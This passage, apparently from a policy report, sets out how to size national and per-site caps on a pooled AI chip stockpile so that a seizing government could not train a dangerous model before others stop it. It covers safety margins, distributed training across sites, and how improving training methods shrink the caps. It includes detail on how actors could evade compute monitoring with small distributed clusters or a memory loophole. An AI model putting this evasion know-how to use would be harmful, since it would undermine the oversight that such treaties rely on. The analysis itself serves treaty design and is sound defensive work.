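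One extra week would lower the cap by 7% in the moderate case and by 19% in the fast one. If the seizer could start training immediately instead of after 14 days, the cap would fall by 13% in the moderate case, to 281,000, and by almost a third in the fast case, to 664,000.

Other states would respond to some hosts faster than to others, so the caps can differ. Suppose that at 15 hosts, other members could stop the chips within the 44 days of the fast case. Together, these hosts could hold about 14.6 million H100-equivalents. Another 17 hosts with a moderate response time could hold the remaining 5.4 million, so the pool would need 32 hosts instead of 62.

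Unequal caps would be hard to negotiate because they would reward countries for being easy to attack. But an equal cap has to be low enough to be safe for the host to which other states would respond most slowly. If even one host fits the slow case, every host is limited to 80,000 chips. If nobody would dare to stop a host, its working time is unlimited and the formula gives a cap of zero.

### Which input matters most

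The formula multiplies and divides its main inputs, so a given percentage change in any of them has a similar effect on the cap. Doubling the utilisation or the working time halves the cap, as does halving the threshold. The inputs differ in how uncertain they are. This table changes one aspect of the reference case at a time.

| Change to the reference case | Host cap (H100-equivalents) | Hosts for a pool of 20 million |
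|---|---|---|
| None | 325,000 | 62 |
| 18% utilisation | 722,000 | 28 |
| 50% utilisation | 260,000 | 77 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 162,000 | 124 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation | 130,000 | 154 |
| Speed implied by Epoch AI's estimate | 100,000 | 200 |
| Working time of 30 days | 974,000 | 21 |
| Working time of 365 days | 80,000 | 250 |
| Danger threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 616 |
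| Danger threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | about 61,600 |

The danger threshold matters most because its four values span a factor of 1,000, while the working time spans a factor of 12 and the training speed, which combines utilisation and precision, spans a factor of about seven. Hidden chips work differently because the formula subtracts them. They hardly matter when the cap is large but can reduce it to zero when it is small.

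The other inputs add little to the uncertainty in the cap. When independent errors multiply, the combined error, measured in powers of ten, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual errors. Suppose an adviser is two-thirds confident of knowing the danger threshold to within a factor of ten, and equally confident of knowing the chip speed, the utilisation and the working time to within a factor of two each. At the same level of confidence, the adviser knows the cap to within a factor of about 13. Knowing the last three inputs exactly would reduce this only to ten.

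The response time still matters. Governments can shorten it by planning and by stationing forces, whereas research into the threshold might show that the threshold is lower than they hoped. Cutting the working time from 90 days to 30 triples the cap, whatever the threshold is. But no plausible improvement in the response would make up for a threshold set 100 times too high.

### Adding a safety margin

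A host exactly at the cap would reach the danger threshold at the moment when other states stopped its chips. Negotiators would want more room than that, and they can get it by dividing the host's total allowance by a safety margin:

host cap = danger threshold ÷ (margin × speed per chip × utilisation × working time) − chips the host controls outside the pool.

With a margin of ten, the reference cap falls to 32,500, the same as with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. After 90 days, a seized run would be only a tenth of the way to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the host would need 900 days of working time to finish. The parties would be safe if the threshold were ten times lower than they believed or if the response took several times longer than planned, but not if both happened. A margin of two would cover two hosts that seized their chips together, if everything else went as expected.

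The calculation should use a best estimate for each input and apply a single, openly chosen safety margin at the end. If a committee of experts instead adds a margin to each input, the margins multiply. A factor of two on each of the threshold, the chip speed, the utilisation and the working time would make the cap 16 times smaller, perhaps without anybody having decided on so large a margin. By comparison, four independent uncertainties of a factor of two each combine to a factor of only four.

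That rule has a weakness, since the errors may not be independent. A host that has prepared well will probably start sooner and reach higher utilisation, and it may choose a moment when other states are busy with a war or an election. The right margin in that example would then be between 4 and 16.

Because the threshold is so uncertain, the margin must be large to make the cap very unlikely to be too high. The adviser described earlier, with a best guess of 10²⁷ FLOP and a spread of 1, would need a margin of about 210 to reduce the chance of too high a cap to 1%, allowing only for uncertainty in the threshold. That gives a cap of about 1,500 chips. If they also allowed for a factor of two in each of the other three inputs, the margin would be about 420 and the cap about 770.

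A pool of 20 million H100-equivalents leaves almost no room for margins of this kind. If all 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty became hosts with equal shares, each would hold about 105,000, which gives a margin of about three in the reference case. The parties would have to reduce the pool to 6.2 million to have a margin of ten with the same 191 hosts.

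## Why a cap per site cannot replace a cap per country

A cap per site does not limit how many chips a government can seize in total, because it could seize every site on its territory on the same day. Some governments might prefer such a cap to a national one, since a large country could keep all its chips by spreading them out. Suppose that no site may hold more than 50,000 H100-equivalents and that a country has 40 sites of that size, or 2 million H100-equivalents in all. If the sites could train together without loss, they would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under 15 days at the reference case's speed, well within the 90 days that a seizer has in that case.

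A site cap alone would protect against this government only if splitting the chips across sites wasted about 84% of their work. For large sites with fast connections, published tests and simulations suggest a loss of 20% or less.

### What a site cap protects against

A site cap restrains a seizer that can take one facility but not the whole country, such as an invading force, a mutinous army unit or a regional government in dispute with the capital. The host cap formula also works for a single site, using that seizer's working time and any chips it already has. At the reference speed, a force that seized a site with 50,000 H100-equivalents would have to keep it running for about 585 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

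If mutineers seized a site, the host's own government would be among those trying to stop them from using the chips. It could cut the power, and its troops would be nearby. If it retook the site within the assumed 14-day start-up delay, no training would take place. Even if the mutineers had 30 days of working time, the formula would allow 974,000 H100-equivalents at one site. That is three times the host cap, which would already keep every site well below that number.

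A separate site cap matters more when a country has more chips than the country cap allows, perhaps because it is a great power that refused a lower total. The site cap would keep a smaller group from seizing most of the country's chips by capturing one site, but it would not restrain the government itself.

A cap per site also helps against an invader that has chips of its own. Suppose a host with 325,000 H100-equivalents, the reference cap, invades a neighbour with the same number. If it captures one site of 50,000, it can finish the dangerous run in 78 days instead of 90. If it captures all the neighbour's chips, it needs 45 days. To allow for one captured site, the parties could require the host cap and the site cap to add up to no more than 325,000. With a site cap of 50,000, each host could then hold up to 275,000, and a pool of 20 million would need 73 hosts instead of 62.

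The agreement would have to define a site carefully. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes three Google data centre sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away. A single military operation might capture several of these sites. Negotiators could count neighbouring facilities as one site, and if they feared that a regional government might seize chips, they could cap the total number of chips in each region.

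### Why distant chips have to exchange updates

In a large training run, many copies of the model train at the same time on different parts of the data. At each step, every copy computes its own corrections to the weights. The software averages these corrections and applies the result to every copy before the next step. Without this averaging, the copies would become separate models, each trained on a fraction of the data.

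If a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes two bytes, each copy must send 2 terabytes after every step. A connection of 400 gigabits per second, a standard speed inside modern data centres, would take 40 seconds to carry that. If a step takes ten seconds, chips that relied on one such connection would spend most of their time waiting. Thousands of connections share the load inside a data centre, but there are far fewer between cities.

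Data traffic also limits the size of a training run on a single site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, runs of up to three months become inefficient above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 20 times the highest danger threshold used for the caps, so this limit would not prevent a dangerous run.

### Exchanging updates less often

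Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then reports how much each weight has changed. The software averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site.

If the sites exchange updates every 24 steps instead of every step, the traffic falls by a factor of 24. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts it by another factor of four. A later version of the method sends the model in pieces while the chips keep training. In the example above, the sites would have four minutes to complete a transfer that takes 40 seconds even without compression. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that methods of this kind often reduce the exchanges by as much as a factor of 500.

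However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them then produces a worse model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this on small models with slow internet connections. When eight copies exchanged updates every 100 steps, the chips were busy 36% of the time. Exchanging every 1,000 steps kept them busy 85% of the time, but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 19 to 28. A government with fibre-optic cables between its data centres could exchange updates more often without leaving its chips idle for as long.

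### The largest runs across several sites

AI companies already train models across several data centres, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither OpenAI nor Google has published the distances between the sites. GPT-4.5 may be the largest known run of this kind.

The largest run over the ordinary internet in the published research is *Covenant-72B* (2026), which trained a model with 72 billion weights on chips that volunteers contributed from many places. The model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in a single data centre. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes the training method, gives a maximum of 20 copies and 30 steps between exchanges.

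The decentralised training run for Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and argues from this that scattered hardware is a poor substitute for a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the compute used in such runs is growing about twentyfold a year and that frontier-scale runs are technically feasible, but says organisers will probably not gather enough chips for one this decade.

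A shortage of chips would not hold back a government that had just seized hundreds of thousands of them. Its position would be closer to that of a company training a model across several of its own data centres. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, to distinguish it from decentralised projects that nobody controls. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt design with 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable and concludes that it is technically feasible. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 gigawatts would power about 10 million H100-equivalents, some 30 times the reference host cap. Nobody has built such a network, but a host at the cap would need a much smaller one.

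### What Google measured in 2026

The best recent measurements come from Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights both in the ordinary way and with the chips divided into eight groups. Each group sent one piece of its model at every step, so the whole model was exchanged once every 24 steps. The divided runs matched the ordinary ones at all three sizes. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the work, gives average benchmark scores of 64.1% for divided training and 64.4% for ordinary training.

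Dividing the chips into 16 groups instead of eight slightly reduced performance. A model with 2 billion weights did about as well on text but scored 33.6 instead of 37.6 on images. The researchers expect larger models and more training data to narrow this gap.

They also tested the method by training a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data centre, though according to Douillard the connections between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Ordinary training over the same connections was more than 20 times slower. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning ordinary training across regions would reserve more bandwidth. The comparison with a single data centre matters more for a chip cap, and it showed that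 distance barely slowed the run.

### MIRI's simulation of small hidden clusters

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives an estimate less favourable to a seizer. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, examined whether a developer could evade the MIRI draft by training on many clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. Each simulated cluster has at most 16 H100-equivalents and communicates over a 100-megabit-per-second home internet connection. The developer has about two years.

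The simulator multiplies the computing done by an efficiency factor:

efficiency = loss from infrequent exchanges × loss from compression × loss from averaging many copies.

Each term is the share of the work that remains, so 1 means no loss. For a model with 250 billion weights that exchanges updates every 50 steps, the first term is about 0.91. Heavy compression gives 0.99. The third term ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and usually matters most. If several clusters must share one copy of the model, the simulator adds a fourth term for the data that passes between them.

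Training is also less efficient when the clusters have too little memory. Each cluster must hold a complete copy of the model unless several share one, so the developer may have to train a small model for too long when a larger model would have made better use of the same computing.

| Training compute | Small clusters needed | Efficiency before the memory penalty | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
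| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 80% | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 60% | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 37% | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 15% | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion |

The efficiency rises again in the last row because pairs of clusters share a copy of the model, which halves the number of copies to average. But the memory penalty is severe at that size. The finished model would be only as good as one trained efficiently in a data centre with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

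Rahman also found a loophole in the MIRI draft, which measured clusters only by their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory instead of 1,280, so they can hold a much larger model. MIRI closed the loophole by requiring inspectors to monitor any cluster with more than 1,280 GB. MIRI's April 2026 summary, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, says the memory limit nearly doubles an evader's costs and forces them to use five times as many clusters. Rahman's full paper, published in May, gives the same fivefold increase but puts the extra cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at roughly 50%.

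*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, suggests that the memory limit might be enough to stop distributed evasion. If not, governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

Neither measure would do much against a government that seized declared sites. A site with 50,000 H100s has more than 3,000 times the memory of the largest unmonitored cluster, so it could easily hold a complete copy of a very large model. The government would also have better connections than home broadband. At 1 gigabit per second, ten times the speed in the table, a simulated run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 16 clusters and reaches 82% efficiency.

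The simulation is more useful for estimating what a host's hidden chips could add to a seized pool. If the host had hidden 42,000 H100-equivalents in tiny clusters with efficiencies of 15% to 40%, they would do as much useful work as 6,300 to 16,800 chips in a large data centre. Subtracting all 42,000 from the host's cap is therefore cautious if the chips are scattered, but not if they are in a few large buildings.

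### How much to discount a divided host's chips

If dividing the chips wastes part of their work, a host can safely hold more of them. Its total allowance is the reference cap divided by the share of the work that remains. The next table, calculated for this report, shows the allowance at several possible shares for a host with no chips outside the pool.

| Share of work that remains | Basis | Host cap (H100-equivalents) | Hosts for a pool of 20 million |
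|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Google's tests with eight groups | 325,000 | 62 |
| 90% | Best estimate for large sites | 361,000 | 56 |
| 82% | Rahman's 16 clusters with faster connections | 396,000 | 51 |
| 60% | Rahman's seven clusters on home internet | 541,000 | 37 |
| 15% | Rahman's 625 clusters on home internet | 2.2 million | 10 |

The best estimate, a 10% loss, is a judgement between Google's tests, which found almost no loss, and Rahman's 18% for small clusters with faster connections. Rahman's formula gives the 10% figure some support. For a model with 250 billion weights that exchanges updates every 24 steps, the formula's terms for infrequent exchanges and compression together give a loss of about 8%. A host with six or seven sites would lose a little more from averaging the copies of the model, though this extra loss shrinks as models grow.

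Applying the figures for home internet to a host would be dangerous. If negotiators assumed that chips spread across sites kept only 15% of their output, and the true share was 90%, a host with 2.2 million H100-equivalents would finish the dangerous run in 15 days.

The 10% estimate is uncertain because all the detailed public tests are far smaller than the runs a cap is meant to prevent. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and Rahman based the main terms of the simulator on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights. The losses could therefore be larger at full scale. But Rahman's assumptions about larger runs are mostly pessimistic, and Covenant-72B did better than several of them predicted. Google's researchers also found that divided training compares better with ordinary training as scale increases.

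Spreading training across sites would lose the host even less if it started from an existing model. Rahman and Kryś et al. agree that later training, including reinforcement learning, is easier to spread across sites than the first stage. If the host used the chips to run copies of a model for research, the sites would hardly need to communicate.

The safest course is to give no discount. A discount for a 10% loss would raise the host cap by only 36,000 H100-equivalents, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the danger threshold.

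### Could an agreement keep the sites from working together?

Negotiators might try to make division more effective by restricting the connections between sites, since slow connections hinder training. In Rahman's simulation, the hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $31 million with a connection of 100 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. But Rahman expects bandwidth limits to work poorly against states. A government that has seized its data centres can also take over the telephone companies and connect the sites itself.

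Rahman sees more promise in a proposed lock that would let chips communicate at high speed only within an approved group. Current chips do not have this lock, and it might fail against the newest training methods, which need little bandwidth between sites. In Google's system, ordinary processors handle the exchange of updates between groups, so a lock on fast connections between AI chips might not affect that exchange.

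### More sites for other states to stop

Dividing chips among several sites can even help a host that seizes them, because other states then have more sites to disable. Google's system kept training when whole groups of chips failed, and brought them back into the run when they recovered. A host using such a system could lose one site and keep training at the others.

Suppose a host has seven equal sites, and other states stop the first after 90 days of working time and another every ten days after that. The sites would train for 120 days on average. To stay below 10²⁷ FLOP, the host could hold only 244,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 325,000 if all the chips were in one building that other states could stop after 90 days. If splitting the run across sites loses 10% of the computing, the limit rises to 271,000, which is still lower than for one building. The disadvantage of having several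 sites disappears if other states can stop them all at the same time.

Dividing the chips between sites does give saboteurs one more target, the cables that connect them. If the host had to fall back on a 2-gigabit-per-second connection, sending 2 terabytes would take more than two hours. The sites could keep training separately in the meantime, but the host would have to compress the updates heavily or accept a worse model. The host could also repair the cables, so cutting them would probably slow the run for a while without ending it.

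### How many sites inspectors can watch

A pool of 20 million H100-equivalents with 50,000 at each site would need 400 sites. If 62 hosts shared them evenly, each would have six or seven. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so international inspection of 400 sites would not be unprecedented.

The comparison is only rough, because a chip site may need closer monitoring than a nuclear one. A data centre can switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run by changing its software, so occasional visits would not be enough. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have continuous access, and both American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve any training run that requires approval.

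If each site always had two inspectors on duty, and it took five people to fill one post day and night, the staff would grow quickly as sites became smaller:

| Site cap (H100-equivalents) | Sites for a pool of 20 million | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 325,000 | 62 | 620 |
| 50,000 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The staffing level is an assumption, and cameras or better chips could reduce the number of staff needed. But a very low site cap would conflict with the MIRI draft's rule against spreading chips over too many places to monitor, though the draft sets no maximum number of places.

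A site cap much below 10,000 H100-equivalents would also make undeclared sites harder to find, weakening the monitoring on which the rest of the agreement depends. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. An undeclared site would also stand out less if thousands of lawful sites were that small.

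Small sites would also constrain any large training run that the parties approved, because its developer would have to split the work across sites, just as a seizer would.

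## How better training methods shrink the caps

All the caps so far assume today's training methods. As researchers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, the danger threshold falls, and so does every cap. The best-known historical estimate is that the compute needed for a given result falls to about a third each year. At that rate, the reference cap of 325,000 H100-equivalents would drop to about 108,000 after one year and 36,000 after two. A pool of 20 million would need 185 hosts after one year and 555 after two.

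### What an efficiency gain is

Suppose developers needed 10²⁶ FLOP last year to train a model to a certain test score, and need 2 × 10²⁵ this year. The efficiency gain is a factor of five. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines progress in AI software this way, and counts better training data as well as better algorithms. The efficiency factor used here is the gain over one year.

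A company can measure the gain from its own records. In an example from Davidson with invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and new methods. It estimates that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is a little over threefold. Part of this gain comes from the larger run, because some methods help more at large scale. In a run of the 2025 size, the old methods might need only 2.5 times as much compute to match the new ones.

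Outsiders rarely have such records, so they work from published models. They can find the smallest training run that reached a given score each year and draw a line through the results, or fit a formula to many models at once.

### The historical estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They used each model's loss on standard collections of text, and assumed that

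loss = A ÷ (effective model size)^α + B ÷ (effective amount of data)^β.

Effective model size and effective data are the actual quantities, each multiplied by a gain that grows by a constant percentage each year. The fit estimates the growth rates that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so multiplying the two gains gives the gain in compute.

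On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). It therefore fell 2.7-fold a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which Scher and colleagues round to three. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in almost all language models since, accounted for a 7.2-fold gain by itself, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and leaves out reinforcement learning. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's review, accepts that this assumption is false and that correcting it could make the growth up to nine times slower.

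### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where the gains came from. At the historical rate, training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when the researchers removed individual improvements from small models and retrained them, they found that the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten.

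Most of the remaining gain that they could reconstruct came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers and from better balancing model size and data. Both changes help more in larger runs. In their tests, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new invention, because developers train larger models and get more benefit from the transformer. This kind of progress should not lower a chip cap, because a danger threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP is already based on a seizer who uses the transformer at full scale. Some of the historical threefold rate may be irrelevant to the caps, but it is hard to say how much, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³. Epoch AI calculates that their findings imply a gain of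 2.23-fold a year at that scale.

If scale matters this much, progress would probably slow under an agreement that stopped training runs from growing. Gundlach and colleagues found gains at small scale of at most 100-fold in 11 years, or about 1.5-fold a year. The gains they measured directly were at most tenfold, or about 1.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also concludes that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the biggest past advances. An efficiency factor of 1.3 is therefore a reasonable guess for a world that has stopped scaling up.

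### Why recent estimates are higher

Most recent estimates are above threefold a year, partly because they include later training. Eli Lifland's best guess, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, is 6.3-fold. Epoch AI's review puts the rate at about tenfold, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and 50-fold. Ho warns that this guess could change from day to day. Tenfold a year would mean that methods improved a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, and Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain so much.

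Better data probably explains a large part of the gains in training efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. They think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from almost anything useful. They also argue that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

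The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with results others have already achieved. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds rates between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. It forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

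Catching up is easier partly because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and used 3% of the compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also allows that progress may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it creates new ones.

A chip cap is meant to prevent the first dangerous model, and whoever seizes the chips cannot distil a model that does not exist. Catch-up rates are therefore too high when the danger threshold is beyond every existing model. They would be appropriate if a company already had a dangerous model and the seizer could obtain enough of its outputs.

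OpenAI's recent loss figures do not settle the question, because larger runs may explain part of the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in larger runs. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. If that explanation is right, the long-run rate may not have changed much, but the gains arrived too suddenly for a yearly schedule.

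### Falling prices are a different trend

The price of an AI model's answers has also dropped quickly, but this is a poor guide to the caps because better methods are only one reason for the drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from competition, which reduces profit margins, and from newer chips, which do more work for each dollar.

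Competition and cheaper hardware do not make a seizure more dangerous at a given cap. A seizer does not pay market prices, and negotiators count capacity in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip already uses up more of a host's allowance. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the price study finds about a threefold improvement a year after removing both effects. That agrees with the historical estimate for training, but the study measures the cost of running a model. A developer can lower that cost by training a smaller model for longer, which may take more training compute.

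### The tightening schedule

If the danger threshold falls by the same factor each year and nothing else changes, then

host cap after t years = today's cap ÷ (efficiency factor)ᵗ.

The next table applies this to the reference case, with no chips outside the pool. It compares the historical rate with the slower rate that might follow if training runs stopped growing.

| Years from now | Host cap at 1.3-fold a year | Hosts for 20 million chips | Host cap at threefold a year | Hosts for 20 million chips |
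|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 325,000 | 62 | 325,000 | 62 |
| 1 | 250,000 | 81 | 108,000 | 185 |
| 2 | 192,000 | 105 | 36,000 | 555 |
| 3 | 148,000 | 136 | 12,000 | 1,663 |
| 4 | 114,000 | 176 | 4,000 | 4,989 |
| 5 | 87,000 | 229 | 1,300 | 14,966 |

The United Nations has 193 member states. If all of them became hosts, they could safely hold the pool for about one year at threefold progress and for a little over four years at 1.3-fold. After that, spreading the chips more widely would no longer be enough. The published estimates give very different deadlines:

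| Estimate | Efficiency factor | Host cap after one year | Time until 193 hosts are too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, as a yearly rate | 1.9 | 171,000 | 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, as a yearly rate | 2.23 | 146,000 | 17 months |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 | 108,000 | 12 months |
| Lifland | 6.3 | 52,000 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 32,500 | 6 months |
| MIRI, catching up | 20 | 16,000 | 5 months |

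The threefold rate is a moderate assumption. It leaves out gains from later training, which would raise it, but includes gains from larger runs, which shouldn't count when setting a cap. Even at the slowest published rate in the table, a large pool would exceed the cap in less than two years.

Errors in the rate also compound. With Epoch AI's range of two to 50, the cap after two years could be anywhere from 130 to 81,000 chips. The highest cap is 625 times the lowest, which approaches the thousandfold spread in the danger thresholds.

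Chips outside the pool bring the deadline closer, because their number does not shrink as the threshold falls. For a country with 42,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the example used earlier, the cap would reach zero after about 22 months if training methods improved threefold each year. The limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. Scher and colleagues note that the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks by a factor of three each year. If 16 H100-equivalents were just safe today, a single H100 would be too many after three years.

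### Which methods a seizer would have

The schedule assumes that a seizer can use the best existing training methods. A host with a leading AI company in its territory probably could, because it could order the company's engineers to help. Other hosts would depend on published research and models, and on whatever they could steal or learn from people they hired.

Public training methods are good enough to affect the caps. The 44-fold gain that Patel and Han measured came entirely from recipes and data that anyone can download. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a published OpenAI model trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of two- to fivefold a year.

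Enthusiasts also publish improvements. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records. METR cautions that methods suited to the contest's 124-million-weight model may not work for one a thousand times larger. A seizer without experience of large runs would have to find out which methods work at that scale, and could waste part of the working time on ones that fail.

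A host without a leading company might be six months behind the best methods. It would then need about 1.7 times as much compute as a leader if methods improve threefold a year, and about 3.2 times as much if they improve tenfold. Negotiators could raise its cap by the same factor, but it is safer to treat the lag as part of the safety margin, because one stolen document or a few new recruits could eliminate the lag.

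A host could also keep its own discoveries secret until it was ready to seize the chips. Estimates based on even the best published methods would then understate what the host could do.

### A fixed timetable

The simplest way to tighten the caps is to write the dates and numbers into the treaty. Hosts would know years ahead how many chips they had to give up, and no later vote could stop the reductions. But the timetable would depend on a forecast of how fast training methods improve. If negotiators assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate was tenfold, the cap would be about 11 times too high after two years.

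Each cap also has to remain safe until the next one takes effect. If training efficiency triples each year and the caps change annually, a host's cap must start at 108,000 H100-equivalents, because a cap of 325,000 would be safe only on the first day. With quarterly changes, it could start at about 247,000.

Frequent, small reductions also give a host less reason to seize its chips, because a host about to lose two thirds of them at once has a reason to seize them first. The risk of seizure would be highest in the days before a large reduction.

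### Reviews based on measured progress

The parties could lower the caps when measurements show that methods have improved, instead of relying on a forecast. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan describes the plan as a series of common limits that companies would cross only after reaching milestones in understanding and monitoring their models.

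A measure based only on pretraining could miss about half of the progress that matters for a cap, if a finding about published models also holds for unpublished ones. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared published models whose pretraining results were equally good. Newer ones still gained in overall capability 52% as fast as the best published models did, presumably because training after pretraining had improved.

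Tests of what models can do also reflect later training. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test without making it much better at other work.

An international inspectorate could instead measure efficiency by training small models with the best methods it knew and recording how much compute they needed to reach a fixed set of results. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes one H100 about seven hours at 40% utilisation, so even hundreds of such runs would need little compute. But small runs would miss methods that help mainly at large scale. A run of 10²² FLOP would occupy 292 H100s for a day, which is still a small number for an agency in charge of millions of chips.

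The inspectorate would also need to know about the methods, so companies would have to disclose them confidentially, and its records would become worth stealing. Even with full disclosure, its measurements would be out of date, and the parties would need time to agree on a lower cap and remove the chips.

### Emergency orders and a default that tightens

If a major discovery appears between reviews, somebody must be able to act at once. The MIRI draft would let its director-general change the training limits immediately for 30 days, and a similar power could cover chip caps. Lowering a chip cap would take longer, though, because somebody has to remove or disable machines, while a lower training limit can take effect as soon as developers receive the order.

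A host that had to cut its stock from 325,000 H100s to 108,000 would have to remove about 3,500 tonnes of servers, or roughly 175 lorry loads. Workers could probably move these within a few weeks if another site was ready. Switching the chips off would not help, since whoever seized them could switch them back on. An emergency order therefore needs either a plan for where the chips will go or locks that a host cannot easily undo.

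These methods work better together. The treaty could set a timetable that applies automatically and let a majority of members speed it up after a review or an emergency. Slowing it down would require broad agreement and good evidence that progress had been slower than expected. A host that wanted to keep its chips would then gain nothing by delaying the talks, because the cap would fall anyway. But if training methods improved only 1.3-fold a year and members could not agree to slow a timetable that assumed threefold, the cap after two years would be more than five times stricter than necessary, and some hosts might leave the agreement.

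### What to do with surplus chips

If training methods became three times as efficient in a year, 62 hosts could then hold only 6.7 million H100-equivalents, and the other 13.3 million would exceed the caps. Ordinary wear would not remove enough chips. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, it would remove at most about 9% a year, while the pool would have to shrink by 67%.

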